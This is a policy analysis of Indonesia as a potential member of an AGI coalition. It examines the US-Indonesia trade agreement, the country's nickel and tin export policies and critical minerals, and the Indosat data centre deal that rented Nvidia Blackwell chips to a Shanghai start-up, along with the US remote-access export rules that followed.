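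The pessimistic reading of the year's changes is that Indonesia made lasting promises in exchange for a tariff rate that lost its legal basis within a day. The Jakarta Post's *The information technology stakes in the US Indonesia trade deal* (2026) predicted in March that the rules on technology suppliers would outlast the tariff provisions and gradually change which companies Indonesia buys from. A more optimistic reading is that Washington has roughly kept its word. In The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026), US trade representative Jamieson Greer said the caps were consistent with the past year's deals: "We're sticking to that in terms of our proposals". An 18 percent cap is slightly lower than the 19 percent Indonesia signed for.

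The optimist has a point about the present administration's intentions. But Indonesia has this tariff rate because American officials chose to propose it, and the ART would not stop them from choosing a higher one.

### Nine months without ratification

In February the White House expected both countries to begin their domestic procedures "in the coming weeks". The ART enters into force 90 days after the two governments notify each other that they have finished, unless they agree on another date.

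Under Indonesia's trade law of 2014, the government has 90 working days after signing to submit an agreement to parliament, which decides whether ratification needs a law or only a presidential regulation. A regulation would probably not satisfy the constitution, because the ART requires Indonesia, among other things, to amend its labour law.

The delay is not unusual in itself. Indonesia signed RCEP, a trade agreement among 15 Asia-Pacific countries, in November 2020, and its parliament did not approve it until August 2022. Parliament also had good reasons to wait in 2026. In the spring, it would have been voting on an ART tariff rate that no longer had a legal basis, and now it might prefer to see what happens at the January hearing.

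The government has started to carry out parts of the agreement. In September it opened discussions on a system of trade controls for goods with both civilian and military uses, starting with the nuclear sector. Budi said this was in line with Indonesia's ART commitments, according to the Chinese-language newspaper Shangbao Indonesia (2026). An American diplomat at the same forum suggested that Indonesia could become a model for the rest of ASEAN (Antara News' *US encourages Indonesia to serve as STM role model for ASEAN* (2026)). The trade ministry has also issued a regulation against imports made with forced labour, and Budi discussed the regulation with American officials in early December (Indonesia Tribune's *Indonesian Ministry of Trade Engages in Dialogue with US* (2026)).

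This makes it hard to argue that Jakarta signed in bad faith. But the government has begun with measures it had other reasons to take. A 2004 UN Security Council resolution already obliges Indonesia to control sensitive exports, and Antara News' *Managing strategic trade for Indonesia's technology value chains* (2026) links such controls to the country's own plans for chips, AI and data centres. The forced-labour regulation might help remove a 10 percent duty. Neither measure requires Indonesia to confront a Chinese company, so they are weak evidence of how it would apply Article 5.1 or the quotas on foreign-owned smelters.

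Indonesia has behaved similarly on the Board of Peace, where it remains a member but has postponed the burdensome commitments. Washington gave it less reason to hurry with the ART, though. Under the proposed tariffs, Vietnam and India would get lower rates if they conclude their agreements, but Indonesia's 18 percent cap does not depend on ratification and seems to have required only its signature.

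### What an AGI coalition could expect

The ART suggests that Indonesia would accept most of the hardware rules a coalition might want. It has already agreed to end-use checks, limits on re-export, data sharing with American investigators and investment screening. An associate member that received chips but no model weights might have to accept little else besides rules on remote access.

Prabowo also signed a clause that could require him to copy American restrictions on China, and his cabinet survived. This complicates the lesson of 1952, which seemed to be that Indonesians object most strongly to treating one side's rivals as their own. The wording probably helped, since the clause names no country and applies only to shared concerns. A coalition could use similar wording, but it would have to accept the ambiguity. Forethought's proposed ban on AI trade with countries not in good standing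 would be of little use if each member could decide for itself whether it shared the concern.

Indonesia also signed under threat of a 32 percent tariff. Governments under that kind of pressure agree to terms they would otherwise refuse, and then have good reason to implement them slowly. A coalition offering access to powerful AI would have a more attractive proposal, so Indonesia might be a more willing member. But the coalition could not assume that Indonesia would again accept so much for so little, particularly if anyone could download a good Chinese model instead.

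The exit clause is the term least suited to an AGI project. Thirty days' notice is tolerable in a trade deal because each side can raise its tariffs again. But a country that left an AGI project would keep what it had learned, and one that was expelled could lose systems its hospitals and banks relied on. Both sides would need a much longer notice period, and Indonesia would need a firmer promise than that Washington "may" take its cooperation into account.

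A coalition should also avoid giving Indonesia most of the benefits at signature, as the tariff caps effectively did. It could release chips and model access in stages, as parliament ratifies the agreement and inspectors gain entry to the data centres. Jakarta could reasonably ask for guaranteed deliveries at each stage, because the tariff it negotiated lost its legal basis in a single day.

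## Nickel, tin and the ban on exporting raw ore

The ART's mineral clauses encourage American companies to invest in Indonesian mining, but some officials in Jakarta want more than investment in return. Antara News' *Critical minerals vital for digital diplomacy in AI race* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Nezar Patria, the deputy minister of communication and digital affairs, said Indonesia should use its critical minerals "to negotiate better access to computing, technology transfer, and manufacturing partnerships". An AGI coalition could offer all three. Nezar's hope rests largely on nickel, because Indonesia gained a nickel-processing industry after it stopped exporting the ore.

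### How the nickel ban worked

Companies must process minerals in Indonesia before exporting them, a policy Indonesians call *hilirisasi*, or downstreaming. A 2009 mining law gave miners five years to prepare, and the government banned nickel ore exports in January 2014. It relaxed the ban in 2017 for companies that were building smelters, then restored it in full on 1 January 2020, two years earlier than planned.

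Indonesian nickel ore is mostly dirt and rock, with only one or two percent nickel. Chinese steelmakers had been shipping it home to make nickel pig iron, a cheap iron-nickel alloy used in stainless steel. After the ban they could buy ore from the Philippines or move their furnaces to Indonesia. Moving meant they didn't have to ship the waste rock. It also gave them cheaper ore than they could buy outside Indonesia, because miners who could no longer export had to sell to local smelters.

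The Chinese company Tsingshan, the world's largest stainless steel producer, invested in Indonesian ore as early as 2009, and Jiangsu Delong, also Chinese, followed in about 2015, according to C4ADS (2025), a Washington non-profit that traces who owns companies. Chinese state banks helped finance these investments. The China Development Bank reportedly put $1.22 billion into the industrial park at Morowali, on Sulawesi, which now employs more than 80,000 people.

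Indonesia mined about a third of the world's nickel in 2019. By 2025 it mined two thirds, or 2.6 million of 3.9 million tonnes, according to Stewart's *Nickel* (2026), a summary for the US Geological Survey. Nickel exports were worth $34 billion in 2023, roughly ten times their value before the ban. The energy minister, Bahlil Lahadalia, wants them to reach $45 billion to $50 billion in 2026, according to *Govt targets up to US$50 billion in nickel exports by 2026* (Antara News, 2026).

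Export values overstate what Indonesians gained, because they include imported equipment and profits that go to foreign owners. In 2023 the economist Faisal Basri argued that about nine tenths of the benefit went to China, a claim the government disputed. The smelters run largely on coal, and C4ADS cites more than 90 deaths at processing plants between 2015 and 2023. In 2024 the US Department of Labor added Indonesian nickel to its list of goods made with forced labour, so an American buyer would have to justify buying it.

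### Who owns the smelters

Thirty-three companies formally share Indonesia's nickel refining capacity, but C4ADS traced most of it to Chinese owners. It used company registries to identify the shareholders of 19 refineries that together hold more than 90 percent of the capacity, and weighted each owner's stake by the refinery's share of the total. At the second layer of ownership, Chinese owners held 61 percent and Indonesians 13 percent. When C4ADS traced ownership to the final owners, through holding companies in places such as Singapore, the Chinese share exceeded 75 percent.

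That figure was for 2023. The share of companies with Chinese backing was 69.9 percent in 2024, according to S&P Global data cited in Decena (2026). The two firms probably classify owners differently, so the lower number is weak evidence that Chinese control is shrinking.

Indonesia still controls the ore, and the smelters' owners cannot move them back to China. This in principle gives the government more power over the owners than it had before they built, but it has been reluctant to use it. For example, it postponed the royalty increases that Chinese companies had complained about in May 2026.

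### The European Union's complaint

The European Union, whose steelmakers also wanted the ore, took Indonesia to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in November 2019. WTO rules generally forbid export bans. Indonesia argued that it faced a critical shortage of ore and needed to conserve it. In November 2022 a WTO panel rejected this defence and found that both the ban and the requirement to process ore domestically broke the rules.

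Indonesia appealed the next month to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no judges because the United States had blocked new appointments for years. The appeal could not be heard, so the panel's ruling did not become binding and Indonesia kept the ban. The government evidently thought that building a domestic industry justified a legal dispute. An AGI coalition that wanted Indonesia to give up downstreaming would need to offer it much more than legal arguments.

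### Too much nickel

The policy succeeded, but the added production drove down the price of nickel. World production of primary nickel has exceeded consumption every year since 2022, and Stewart puts the surplus at 182,000 tonnes for 2024 and 189,000 for the first nine months of 2025. The average price fell from $25,815 a tonne in 2022 to about $15,000 in 2025.

Bahlil blames Indonesian overproduction. In early November he asked producers for "some restraint" and put the global oversupply at 800,000 tonnes, according to Antara News' *Indonesia urges nickel producers to curb output amid falling prices* (2026). A month earlier he had put it at 2.5 million tonnes, which is nearly two thirds of what the world mines in a year and probably includes idle capacity. At that time he was considering a moratorium on new smelters that make only semi-finished products (Antara News, *Indonesia considers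 moratorium on new nickel smelters amid oversupply*, 2026). Indonesia had already restricted approvals for such plants in 2025.

The government's main tool is the annual mining quota, which it has managed inconsistently. In 2025 it approved 379 million tonnes of ore, of which miners dug about 320 million. In August 2026 the miners' association expected that year's quotas to stay at 260 to 270 million tonnes (Reuters, *Indonesian nickel miner group says 2026 production quota additions to be granted*, 2026). The association said approvals had risen to 372 million by December (Eastmoney, 2026).

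Actual mining did fall. The association reported that no more than 230 million tonnes were mined from January to October, an annual rate of about 276 million. It also expected smelters to import at least 22 million tonnes of ore this year, even though Indonesia has more nickel than any other country. Shangbao Indonesia (2026) reported that the ministry now plans a quota of 225 to 250 million tonnes for 2027. If the ministry keeps to that quota, it will move closer to the limits on smelter output that Washington sought in the ART, though for its own reasons.

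Low nickel prices help Indonesia in one way, by driving out competitors. Stewart estimates that Australian nickel output fell 54 percent in 2025 as companies mothballed mines. The government will also soon have more control over exports. From January 2027 at the latest, a state company called DSI will handle export clearance for all coal, palm oil and ferroalloys, the group that includes ferronickel. Antara News' *Indonesia's strategic resource export procedures unchanged* (2026) lists a stronger position in trade negotiations among the aims. The trade minister insists that exporters will still deal directly with their buyers, but having one company clear all these exports will make it easier for the government to restrict them.

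### What AI needs from Indonesia

Indonesia dominates nickel production, but nickel matters little to AI. More than 85 percent of the nickel used in the United States goes into stainless steel, alloy steel and nickel alloys, according to Stewart. Batteries are the other big use worldwide. Data centres contain some nickel in plated contacts and backup batteries, though a common type of lithium battery uses none. Gas turbines, which power some data centres, need high-grade nickel alloys, but Indonesian smelters mostly produce the lower grade that suits stainless steel. They can refine it further.

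The United States also buys its nickel elsewhere. Canada, Norway, Australia and Brazil supplied 70 percent of its primary nickel imports from 2021 to 2024, and recycled scrap covers about 60 percent of its total consumption. Builders can substitute low-nickel steels in many uses. American companies that use nickel held about 25,000 tonnes at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of a year's primary consumption. The government's stockpile of 9,700 tonnes in Kentucky is less useful because all of it is radioactively contaminated.

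Tin is more directly connected to chips than nickel is. More than half of the world's tin becomes solder, which joins components to circuit boards, according to Petromindo's *IEA sees firm tin outlook as Indonesia, Myanmar supply constraints persist*. Indonesia was the second-largest producer in 2025, with 61,000 of 290,000 tonnes, or 21 percent, behind China with 71,000 (Friedline, 2026, in the USGS summary *Tin*). Nezar has called Indonesia the largest producer (RRI's *Indonesia Takes a Strategic Position in the Global AI Supply Chain*, 2026), an understandable mistake, since China uses most of its own tin and Indonesia is usually the largest exporter of refined metal.

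Indonesia supplied only 15 percent of American refined tin imports from 2021 to 2024, behind Peru and Bolivia. This understates American dependence, because the United States also imports many circuit boards from Asian factories that use Indonesian tin. Epoxy resins can replace solder in some uses. American stocks at the end of 2025 would have covered about ten weeks of domestic consumption. A company is building a tin plant in Virginia, with a related $19 million defence award.

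AI data centres need a lot of copper to carry electricity. Indonesia mines only about 5 percent of the world's copper, even with the giant Grasberg mine. In September 2025 a mudslide at Grasberg killed seven workers and halted most of the mine's output for months. Copper prices rose, but data centre construction continued.

Silica sand, the raw material for silicon, gives Indonesia much less leverage. Nezar points to Indonesian reserves of 340 million tonnes (Antara News' *Indonesia targets global semiconductor supply chain role*, 2026), but many countries have plenty of sand. The hard part is purifying silicon until almost no foreign atoms remain, which a few companies in Germany, the United States and Japan do for most chipmakers. The chip industry uses only tens of thousands of tonnes of this silicon a year, so the size of Indonesia's reserves adds nothing to its leverage.

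Nezar rightly calls Indonesia the second-largest producer of cobalt, which is mined with its nickel, but the Democratic Republic of the Congo mines about three quarters of the world's supply. He has also described indium, a metal used in optical connections, as a by-product of nickel processing, but it normally comes from refining zinc.

### Rare earths and the Americans

Rare earths could be worth more to a coalition than any of these, because China refines around nine tenths of the world's supply and has restricted exports. They go into the magnets in hard drives and cooling fans and the compounds that polish chip wafers. Waste from Indonesian tin mines contains some rare earths.

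So far Indonesia produces only small amounts of rare earths, all as a by-product (Reuters' *Indonesia seeks to resolve mineral export bottlenecks caused by rare earth content*, 2026). In July it had not yet decided how much rare earth material other mineral shipments could contain, and the uncertainty held up exports. Exports resumed in August while officials revised the rules (Antara News' *Indonesia resumes mineral exports amid rare-earth rule revision*, 2026). Around the same time, the president's chief of staff was still calling for an integrated industry (Antara News' *Indonesia seeks integrated rare earth ecosystem for resilience*, 2026), which suggests that the plans are at an early stage.

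The ART provides for cooperation with American companies on rare earths, from mining to finished products. So far, mostly talks and research have followed. In October the trade minister, Budi Santoso, met the US Chamber of Commerce (Antara News, *Indonesia, US strengthen cooperation on rare earths*, 2026). The next month two American universities were looking for Indonesian partners to study recovering rare earths from waste (Karyza, *US universities eye rare earth recovery research with Indonesian partners*, 2026). The US is also trying to build critical mineral supply chains with ASEAN as a whole (Antara News, *US seeks critical minerals supply chain cooperation with ASEAN*, 2026), so Indonesia will have to compete with its neighbours.

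### A worked example: no Indonesian tin

Tin is the fairest test of Indonesia's power over AI, because Indonesia supplies a large share of it and it is used directly in electronics. Suppose Indonesia stopped all tin exports just as a company was about to build a 100-megawatt AI data centre.

Assume the data centre costs $4 billion, including its chips, and contains 50 tonnes of tin. Both numbers are rough, and the tin figure is deliberately high. If each server rack draws 125 kilowatts, the site has 800 racks, so 50 tonnes would be more than 60 kilograms of tin per rack. The true amount is probably several times smaller.

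The price estimate starts from $33,000 a tonne, the 2025 average in Friedline's data. It assumes that the halt removes 21 percent of world supply and that nobody releases stocks, recycles more or opens another mine, so buyers must cut their consumption to 79 percent of its old level. If the elasticity of demand is −0.15, meaning that a 10 percent price rise reduces demand by about 1.5 percent, the price would have to multiply by 0.79^(−1/0.15), or about 4.8. Rounding that up to five gives $165,000 a tonne.

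If suppliers pass on the whole increase, the data centre's tin costs an extra 50 × $132,000, or $6.6 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of the $4 billion. Even a tenfold price rise would add less than 0.4 percent. Tin has become more expensive since 2025, and Petromindo reports that the price nearly doubled between January 2024 and early 2026, but doubling the starting price would only double these percentages.

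A shortage could do more damage by causing delays. In the Carnegie paper's model, a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt data centre about $550 million, so the owner would lose $6.6 million in four or five days. If a missing shipment of solder held up the circuit boards for a month, the delay would cost several times more than the tin. But because delays are so expensive, AI companies would outbid almost anyone for the remaining tin, and makers of food cans and cheap appliances would run short long before Nvidia's suppliers.

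In early 2024, slow licensing reduced Indonesia's refined tin exports to almost nothing for two months, and prices rose only modestly. Traders knew the licences would come eventually, so a deliberate, open-ended halt would alarm them more. It would also cost Indonesia about $2 billion a year in sales at 2025 prices.

### "We are not opening exports of raw minerals"

Less than two days after the ART's signing, Indonesian officials said its clause on mineral exports did not cover ore. "We are not opening exports of raw minerals", Bahlil said at a briefing in Washington on 20 February, the day after the signing (Jakarta Globe, *Indonesia sticks to downstream industrialization rule for critical minerals*, 2026). Airlangga Hartarto, the coordinating minister for economic affairs, said the clause covered only minerals that had gone through secondary processing (Petromindo, *Indonesia rules out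 raw mineral exports as US seeks smelter curbs*, 2026).

Bahlil offered American companies the same deal that Chinese companies had taken. The Americans could mine alone or with Indonesian state companies, build a smelter, and export its output. His model was the copper smelter that Freeport's Indonesian company had built for nearly $4 billion. He added that American companies would get the same treatment as those from other countries.

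The government repeatedly let Freeport export unrefined copper concentrate after deadlines for stopping, because the company's smelter was late and then caught fire. Jakarta seems committed to the ban but willing to extend its deadlines. A coalition could probably negotiate a long transition period for a mine that served its supply chain, but not a permanent exemption.

Officials have since extended the downstreaming argument to AI. In October the energy ministry named data centres among the markets for processed minerals up to 2030 (Antara News' *Ministry targets data centers, energy storage as downstreaming markets*, 2026). That month Nezar also described nickel and copper as essential to AI infrastructure (Antara News' *Indonesia sees critical minerals boosting domestic AI industry*, 2026). In *Semiconductor diplomacy*, Jailani (2026) proposes trading raw mineral wealth for technology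 transfers, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on exporting raw minerals.

Nezar has acknowledged that Indonesia still has far to go. In a July speech, he said the country needed its own "choke point", comparable to Taiwan's chip factories or the Dutch machines that print chips. He then described asking at a semiconductor plant on the Indonesian island of Batam which parts came from Indonesia. According to GovInsider's *Indonesia seeks control over global AI supply chain through critical minerals*, a worker replied, "None, sir", and even the gold wire was Japanese.

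### How much bargaining power

There is a good case that the minerals give Indonesia real bargaining power. Few countries dominate any commodity as Indonesia dominates nickel, and its government has shown that it will restrict exports, ignore an adverse ruling and wait for investors to come. The many clauses about minerals in the ART show that Washington wants them too. Bargaining power depends on how much the other side wants something, and American officials may make concessions to weaken China's control of nickel even if no data centre depends on it.

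The nickel ban is a poor model for getting chips or model access. It worked because ore is bulky and makes up a large part of the cost of nickel pig iron, so a smelter saves money by moving to the mine. The tin in a server is worth almost nothing compared with the server. A chipmaker chooses its location for engineers, reliable power and nearby suppliers, and would rather pay five times as much for solder than build a factory in Indonesia to get it. Even the investment ministry wants to use tin to make chemicals for bottle manufacturing, according to Antara News' *Indonesia eyes tin chemicals to replicate nickel downstream success* (2026).

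Chinese ownership weakens the threat further. If a coalition wanted nickel free of Chinese control, Indonesia could offer it only a minority of its smelters. New smelters would take years to build, and Indonesia's restrictions on semi-finished nickel now apply to American newcomers too. The mining executives and analysts whom Decena interviewed expect the mix of investors to broaden gradually, with Chinese companies remaining important for years. Nickel was already exempt from Trump's tariffs, so the ART changed little for companies deciding where to buy it.

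A nickel embargo would also hurt China more than the United States. Most of Indonesia's nickel goes to China, whose steel mills and battery makers would suffer first, while American buyers would turn to Canada and scrap. Indonesia's minerals therefore give it more power over China than over an American-led coalition. That power could still help Indonesia join one, because China would have to consider the risk to its furnaces on Sulawesi before punishing Indonesia for signing. But using it would risk exports worth more than 2 percent of Indonesia's economy, and the royalty episode suggests that Prabowo's government would rather avoid such a standoff.

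Indonesia would do better to offer the coalition minerals than to threaten to withhold them. A long-term tin contract, or a rare earth plant outside Chinese control, would be a modest but useful contribution to the coalition's supply chain. It might bring Indonesia investment and perhaps easier licences for chips. It seems unlikely to bring access to model weights, which members would guard even if tin became expensive.

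## Data centres and the Nvidia chips rented to a Chinese company

Indonesia's minerals are a tiny part of the cost of an AI data centre, but a data centre also needs land, permits and electricity, and a country that provided them would gain influence in the coalition that Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose. Indonesia wants to be a host, and on 4 December, Antara News' *Indonesia to develop data center ecosystem through 2030* (2026) reported that the government will expand the country's data centres in stages until the end of the decade. The best guide to what hosting involves is a 2025 deal in which an Indonesian telecoms company bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's newest chips for a customer from Shanghai.

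### Jakarta, Batam and Johor

More than 60 percent of Indonesia's data centres are in Greater Jakarta and on the island of Batam, according to *Deciphering Indonesia's data center dilemma* (Setiawan, 2026). Jakarta has the banks, ministries and internet companies that need computing nearby. Batam attracts data centres because it is about 20 kilometres from Singapore, which has little spare land or power and stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022. In 2025, Greater Jakarta had a few hundred megawatts of data-centre capacity in operation, and Batam had tens of megawatts.

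Most of the demand Singapore turned away went to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait. Its data centre capacity grew from about 10 megawatts in 2021 to several hundred in 2025, with several gigawatts more planned or under construction. Johor has a land connection to Singapore, while Batam depends on undersea cables. An AI company that finds Batam's terms too demanding therefore has an established alternative about an hour away.

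Indonesia plans much more data-centre capacity than it has built. The agency that runs Batam's free-trade zone is overseeing a $5 billion investment in an AI data centre, according to Antara News. Firmus Technologies, an Australian company backed by Nvidia, is among those planning to build on the island. Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, the country's second-largest mobile carrier, has the largest target. In August it launched Zankore, a platform meant to reach 1 gigawatt of Nvidia-based capacity, according to *Indosat launches Zankore by Indosat to serve Asia-Pacific’s AI demand* (2026), sponsored content in The Jakarta Post that gives the company's own view of its prospects.

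In an interview for *Indosat CEO Vikram Sinha is building an AI for Indonesia's local languages* (Gordon, 2026), Indosat's chief executive said the company had close to 800 megawatts of approved power, and added, "The U.S. doesn't have power." Approval is far from a working connection, but it would still attract a company that has waited years for a grid connection in Virginia.

Coal generates around three fifths of Indonesia's electricity. The state utility ordered too many coal plants for Java in the 2010s, so the island has spare capacity that a data centre could use fairly soon. Batam has its own grid, which runs mostly on natural gas. Neither grid supplies the clean power that Phillips-Robins and colleagues want from a host, and a company with climate targets would have to pay for new solar or geothermal plants or explain why it hadn't. In *Indonesia's AI data center ambition needs a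 resource rule book*, Taufik and Sukma (2026) warn that without strict limits the data centre boom could also drain water supplies and harm nearby communities.

### Sahabat-AI and the unfinished rules

Indosat also developed an open-source language model, Sahabat-AI, with the Indonesian technology company GoTo. The model is for Indonesian and regional languages such as Batak. Sinha argues that a model trained elsewhere will miss cultural nuances. But he told Gordon that his team did not know how to make a business case for Sahabat-AI, and he described it as a platform for start-ups rather than a product to be measured by its number of users.

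The first versions of Sahabat-AI, Indonesia's best-known AI model, date from 2024. The developers took open models from two American companies, Google and Meta, and trained them further on Indonesian text, which is a sensible way to get a useful model cheaply.

The government's AI policy is still unsettled. In August 2025 the communications ministry published a draft national roadmap, and officials promised two presidential regulations, one to adopt the roadmap and one on AI ethics. Almost a year later the Jakarta Post still described the country's AI rules as near launch, with American technology companies putting pressure on the government. It is unclear whether Prabowo has since signed the two regulations. A coalition would want to know, because a presidential regulation could require data centre operators to check who their customers are.

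That same month, Nezar Patria, the deputy minister who hopes to trade minerals for computing, said "We are nowhere in the global supply chain" as he recalled the Batam chip plant and its imported parts (Juwita, 2026, *Indonesia 'nowhere' in global AI supply chain, deputy minister says*).

The remark applies to data centres too. The building, the power and some of the staff are Indonesian, but most of the money goes on imported servers. One official answer is to move into chip design, which costs far less than building a chip factory. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Navigating Among Giants* describes a February 2026 agreement with Arm, the British company whose designs are in most of the world's phones. Indonesia is investing an initial $125 million and wants to train 15,000 engineers. Even if this works, it will be years before an Indonesian design could replace anything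 Indosat buys from Nvidia.

### Thirty-two racks in Jakarta

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal traced a shipment of Nvidia chips from California to Jakarta. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* gives the fullest summary. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a Californian company that builds AI servers. Aivres sold 32 GB200 server racks to Indosat for about $100 million. Each rack holds 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, so Indosat got 2,304 chips that Nvidia may not sell to China.

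Before Indosat bought them, Aivres had helped it find a customer, INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. INF's founder, Qi Yuan, is a Chinese-born American citizen who also heads the AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai. People from the university reportedly took part in the negotiations, but only INF signed the contract. The racks were in place by October 2025.

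PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* reports that the servers went to China. This is probably a misreading, because Tom's Hardware places them at an Indosat site in Jakarta. Sending them to China would also have required an American licence, which would contradict the lawyers who called the arrangement legal.

The companies all defended the deal. Nvidia said its compliance team had checked and cleared its partners before they received anything, and it criticised the Biden administration's export rules for ceding ground to foreign rivals. INF said it did no military research and complied with American export controls. Sinha did not discuss INF by name, but said that American and Chinese customers went through the same regulation and that "if it clears all the regulations, we support it."

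According to PC Gamer, Aivres's parent company is one-third owned by Inspur, a Chinese company that the United States blacklisted in 2023 for alleged work on military supercomputers. As an American company, Aivres could still buy from Nvidia. A coalition that vetted only its Indonesian members would have missed the connection to Inspur, because Aivres was in California.

### Why lawyers called it legal

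The legal argument had three parts. None of the companies that would own or use the chips was on the Entity List, the American blacklist that the ART also refers to, and neither was Fudan.

Indonesia could also still receive the chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. A former Biden official told the Journal that the rule would have let the government examine the customers behind such a sale, which the companies now had to do themselves.

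The last part matters most because it had nothing to do with Indonesia. American officials had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power over a network was not an export. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that a data centre could therefore give remote access to customers in countries to which exporting the chips would have required a licence. Some military uses were excepted, which is presumably why INF stressed that it had no such uses.

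Malaysia faced a similar case a few months earlier. According to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025), Chinese engineers reportedly flew there in March 2025 with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia servers in local data centres, so they did not need to take any chips back to China.

### How Washington changed the rules

In January 2026 the United States published a rule in the Federal Register that made it easier to sell some chips to China itself. Officials would consider licences case by case for the Nvidia H200, an older chip than Blackwell, and for weaker chips.

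But rules on newer chips outside China became stricter. On 31 May the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going. *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (Freifeld, 2026) describes this as closing a loophole that the department had created a year earlier. Indosat is not a Chinese company, so the guidance alone would not have stopped its purchase. The guidance also did not require genuine data centre operators to shut down what they were running.

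The rule that does affect Indosat is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It took effect on 19 November and has two main parts that concern Indonesia.

Its first part deals with renting. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre that already has its chips also needs a licence if it later starts providing significant computing power to Chinese customers. Online shops and social media companies can still rent chips for their recommendation systems.

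"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. By Nvidia's published figures, each chip in a GB200 rack scores about 40,000, so the limit is around 300 chips, or slightly more than four racks. INF's 32 racks would come to about 92 million, nearly eight times the limit. An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer over several sites, because linked data centres count together, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

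Operators that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If INF still rents all 32 racks, Indosat has to apply by then, reduce the service, or risk losing access to future chips. The bureau also made what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier deals of this kind were legal. The lawyers who cleared the Indosat sale in 2025 may therefore have to argue the point again, even if they were right.

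The second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. The bureau says these countries present a higher than normal risk of diversion. Shipments for companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports them. Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in Jakarta without a licence, while Indosat and Firmus could not. In practice this pushes AI computing in Indonesia towards American owners.

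The Commerce Department also said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might restrict imports from them. Such restrictions could cost Indonesia, whose exporters already face new American tariffs, far more than the chips.

### A halt within days

Nvidia went further than the rule required. By 26 November the Financial Times had reported that the company had suspended shipments of AI servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Dell and Supermicro, which build servers with Nvidia's chips, told customers that Nvidia would not release their orders. Nobody outside Nvidia seems to know how long the suspension will last.

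Nvidia had reason to be cautious because it had been under scrutiny over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company. The Commerce Department has since blacklisted Megaspeed and other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Even before the rule, Nvidia was reportedly telling foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). The day after the rule came out, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reported that Nvidia was warning customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients.

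Indonesia's reaction was mild. Meutya Hafid, the communications minister, promised to agree a single position among ministries, enforce existing rules against misuse, and talk to Washington about how licensing would work, according to Antara News. She urged data centre operators to know who their customers were and what they used the computers for. She pointed out that most AI services the public uses fall outside the rule. Analysts in CNA's *US AI chip export curbs* (2026) were gloomier and warned of effects on investment and operations.

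The minister's advice is close to what a coalition would ask for, but it is not binding. Neighbouring Malaysia went further in July 2025, when it began requiring permits to export or tranship American AI chips, but Washington still put it on the list. So far, neither Malaysia's permits nor Indonesia's promises in the ART have earned a visible exemption.

On 1 December, Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, offered to work with Indonesia on secure AI exports, which leaves room for a deal. He added that only trusted partners would keep their access to American technology. But the State Department may not make the decision. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the November rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

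### How much help a rival could get

The danger from INF's racks depends on what INF could train with them. Assuming each chip can do 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, and a real training run achieves 40 percent of that, 2,304 chips would do about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, or 1.8 × 10²⁵ in 90 days. That is roughly what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which was a frontier model in early 2023 and is far behind now.

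At this rate INF would need about 14 years to reach Forethought's limit of 10²⁷ operations for non-members in good standing, so the deal by itself was no threat to an AGI project.

Thirty-two racks at about 125 kilowatts each draw 4 megawatts, but Indosat's target is 1 gigawatt. If it reached that with similar equipment and rented all of it to one customer, that customer could pass 10²⁷ operations in about three weeks. A customer that large would be hard to hide, but a Chinese laboratory could also rent smaller amounts through several companies. In its pledge, Forethought seems to assume that a country's own developers are the ones to watch. Indonesia has none near the frontier, so a breach is more likely to come from a foreign tenant.

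The remote-access rule makes sense for a coalition that wants to slow its rivals, although 300 chips is a very cautious threshold. The United States now considers selling H200s outright to Chinese buyers, but the Blackwell chips that the Chinese start-up rents are considerably faster. There is a respectable argument that the coalition should prefer renting to selling, because chips in Jakarta, unlike those in Shanghai, can be switched off if the US government objects. However, switching them off does nothing about a model the customer has already trained and downloaded.

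It is harder to find out who the customer is. INF was the only signatory, but a university's representatives were reportedly present, and critics of such deals argue that Beijing can make any Chinese company share its work. An Indonesian operator has little chance of finding out who ultimately benefits, but it could record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, and let inspectors check the records. A coalition would probably make that a condition of supplying any large Indonesian site.

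### Why Indosat served a Chinese customer

From Jakarta, the deal looks like ordinary business. The purchase price was nearly a third of Indosat's 2025 profit of $320 million, so it made sense to find a customer before buying. Local banks and mining companies already use an older Nvidia cluster that Indosat runs. But INF was ready to fill 32 racks of the newest chips, and apparently no Indonesian customer was.

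The deal was also a form of hedging, whether or not Indosat intended it that way. An American company got the sale, a Chinese company got the computing, and Indonesia got a facility it could later use for other purposes. Sinha's answer that Indosat treats every customer alike is almost a commercial version of Indonesia's free and active foreign policy.

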